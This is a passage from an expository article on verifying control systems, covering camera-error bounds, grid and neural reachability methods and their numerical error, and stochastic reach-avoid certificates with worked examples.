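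The 99.68 per cent figure is the share of single-image errors that fall within the bounds, not the probability that a run is safe. If the camera took ten images a second and their errors were independent, about 47 per cent of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. The proof doesn't cover those runs, although one bad image would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway. With bounds that cover 99.7 per cent of errors, the original steering formula fails, but Lin and colleagues found other settings that remain safe.

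### The cost and accuracy of the grid

With 100 points per variable, a grid has a million points for three state variables and 10¹² for six. The competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables and would need 10²⁴ points. A finer grid improves accuracy, but Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that it is hard to predict how fine the grid must be.

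Numerical error may make a computed tube too small. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that existing Hamilton-Jacobi solvers generally do not account for the error from replacing a continuous region with a grid, so their results are not guaranteed to be either over- or under-approximations. Their examples include the solver used for RoVer-CoRe. Lin and colleagues call their analysis sound, but this applies to the exact solution of their equation, not necessarily to the computed one. A state just outside the computed tube could still lead to a collision. Numerical error may also explain some of the difference in volume from NNV.

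Tabbara and colleagues replace the single value at each grid point with a lower and an upper bound for each cell. Every state in the cell succeeds if the lower bound is positive and fails if the upper bound is zero or negative. Otherwise, the cell remains undecided and the method splits it. Their value function also accounts for reaching the target. For a run that reaches the target at time t, the value is the smaller of how far inside the target the state is at t and the run's smallest distance from the unsafe set by then.

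This method works in discrete time and looks for the best commands, whereas RoVer-CoRe analyses a given network. The method classified 88 to 98 per cent of the state space for systems with two to four variables. For a bicycle model with five variables, it ran out of memory after classifying 11.5 per cent.

Solanki and colleagues replace the grid with a neural network that learns the value function. A solver then tries to prove that the network's error in the differential equation is below ε₂ everywhere, and that its error at the final time is below ε₁. If so, the learned value at time t differs from the true one by at most

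ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

With ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.02 and one second left, a state with a learned value of 0.05 is certainly safe, but a state with a value of 0.02 could be safe or unsafe. If the solver finds a point where the error is too large, training resumes near that point. The paper's example has only two state variables. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) computes the value function by random sampling and also leaves a band of undecided states, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

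### When the noise has no bound

All these methods assume that the error is bounded. Engineers often model sensor noise with a normal distribution, which is unbounded. If e in the first loop follows such a distribution, any state is possible after one step, so no flowpipe could prove that the loop avoids the unsafe set. The requirement then has to be probabilistic. From every initial state, the probability of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set must be at least ρ.

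A reach-avoid certificate proves such a claim without following any trajectories. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, define it as a function C(x) that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- C is at most 1 in the initial set.
- C is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe set.
- Outside the target, C falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step, except where it is already 1/(1 − ρ) or more.

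For ρ = 0.9, C must be at least 10 in the unsafe set. Since C starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average, it can reach 10 in at most a tenth of runs. In the remaining runs, C cannot keep falling forever because it is never negative, so the state must eventually enter the target.

For the first loop, let e have a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The target is all states within 0.1 of zero, and states 5 or more from zero are unsafe. The certificate C(x) = x² is at most 1 at the start and at least 25 in the unsafe set. The average of C after one step is 0.25x² + 0.0025, so outside the target C falls by at least 0.005 on average. This proves a success probability of at least 1 − 1/25, or 96 per cent. With C(x) = x⁴, which also meets the conditions, the bound rises to 99.84 per cent. A low certified probability may therefore result from the choice of certificate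 rather than the controller.

These conditions set no deadline for reaching the target. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses certificates that change over time, which can give a lower bound on the probability of success within a fixed number of steps.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

For a neural-network controller, the certificate is usually another neural network, trained to meet the three conditions at sampled states. A verifier then divides the state space into cells and tries to prove the conditions for every state in each cell, using interval bounds and limits on how fast the functions can change.

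With C(x) = x², consider the cell from 0.1 to 0.2. The current value is at least 0.01, while the average next value is at most 0.0125. These bounds don't prove that C falls on average, even though it does everywhere in the cell. If the verifier cuts the cell at 0.15, the current value in the left half is still at least 0.01, but the average next value is now at most 0.0081. In the right half, the bounds are 0.0225 and 0.0125, so both halves pass.

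If a cell certainly violates a condition, the verifier returns it to the training procedure as a counterexample. Training and verification alternate until every cell passes or time runs out. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive because the certificate may need more training, the cells may still be too large, or the required probability may be higher than the true one.

A finished certificate can remain useful if part of the environment changes. Lutz and colleagues find the lowest value m of C in the changed region. If m is at least 1, the certificate still proves a probability equal to the lower of 1 − 1/m and the original ρ, however the system behaves there. In a warehouse example, an obstacle in a side room reduced the certified probability from 0.88 to 0.70 without retraining.

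Lutz and colleagues assume bounded noise and a bounded state space. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why these assumptions matter in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*. If C is defined only in a bounded region and the noise can carry the state outside it, the average next value of C is undefined. Requiring C to be at least 1/(1 − ρ) everywhere outside the region solves this problem. Another type of certificate also requires a positive probability of staying safe forever. With normally distributed noise added to the state at each step and a bounded safe set, this probability is zero because some error will eventually push the state out, though the system may still have a good chance of reaching its target first.

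Cao and colleagues also show that we can conclude little about a system from a failed search for a certificate. For a predator-prey model, they took about 6 seconds to find a polynomial certificate that proves a success probability of at least 0.9. Their search for a neural certificate failed on the same model, although they allowed only small networks and ten rounds of training. To disprove a claimed probability, a tool needs a different function that gives an upper bound. They obtain this function by reversing the inequalities in one set of conditions.

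They left open whether one type of certificate must exist for a whole initial set whenever the true probability for every state in the set is above the required one. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves a result of this kind under additional assumptions. Even when a certificate exists, the training procedure has to find it and the verifier has to confirm it in every cell.
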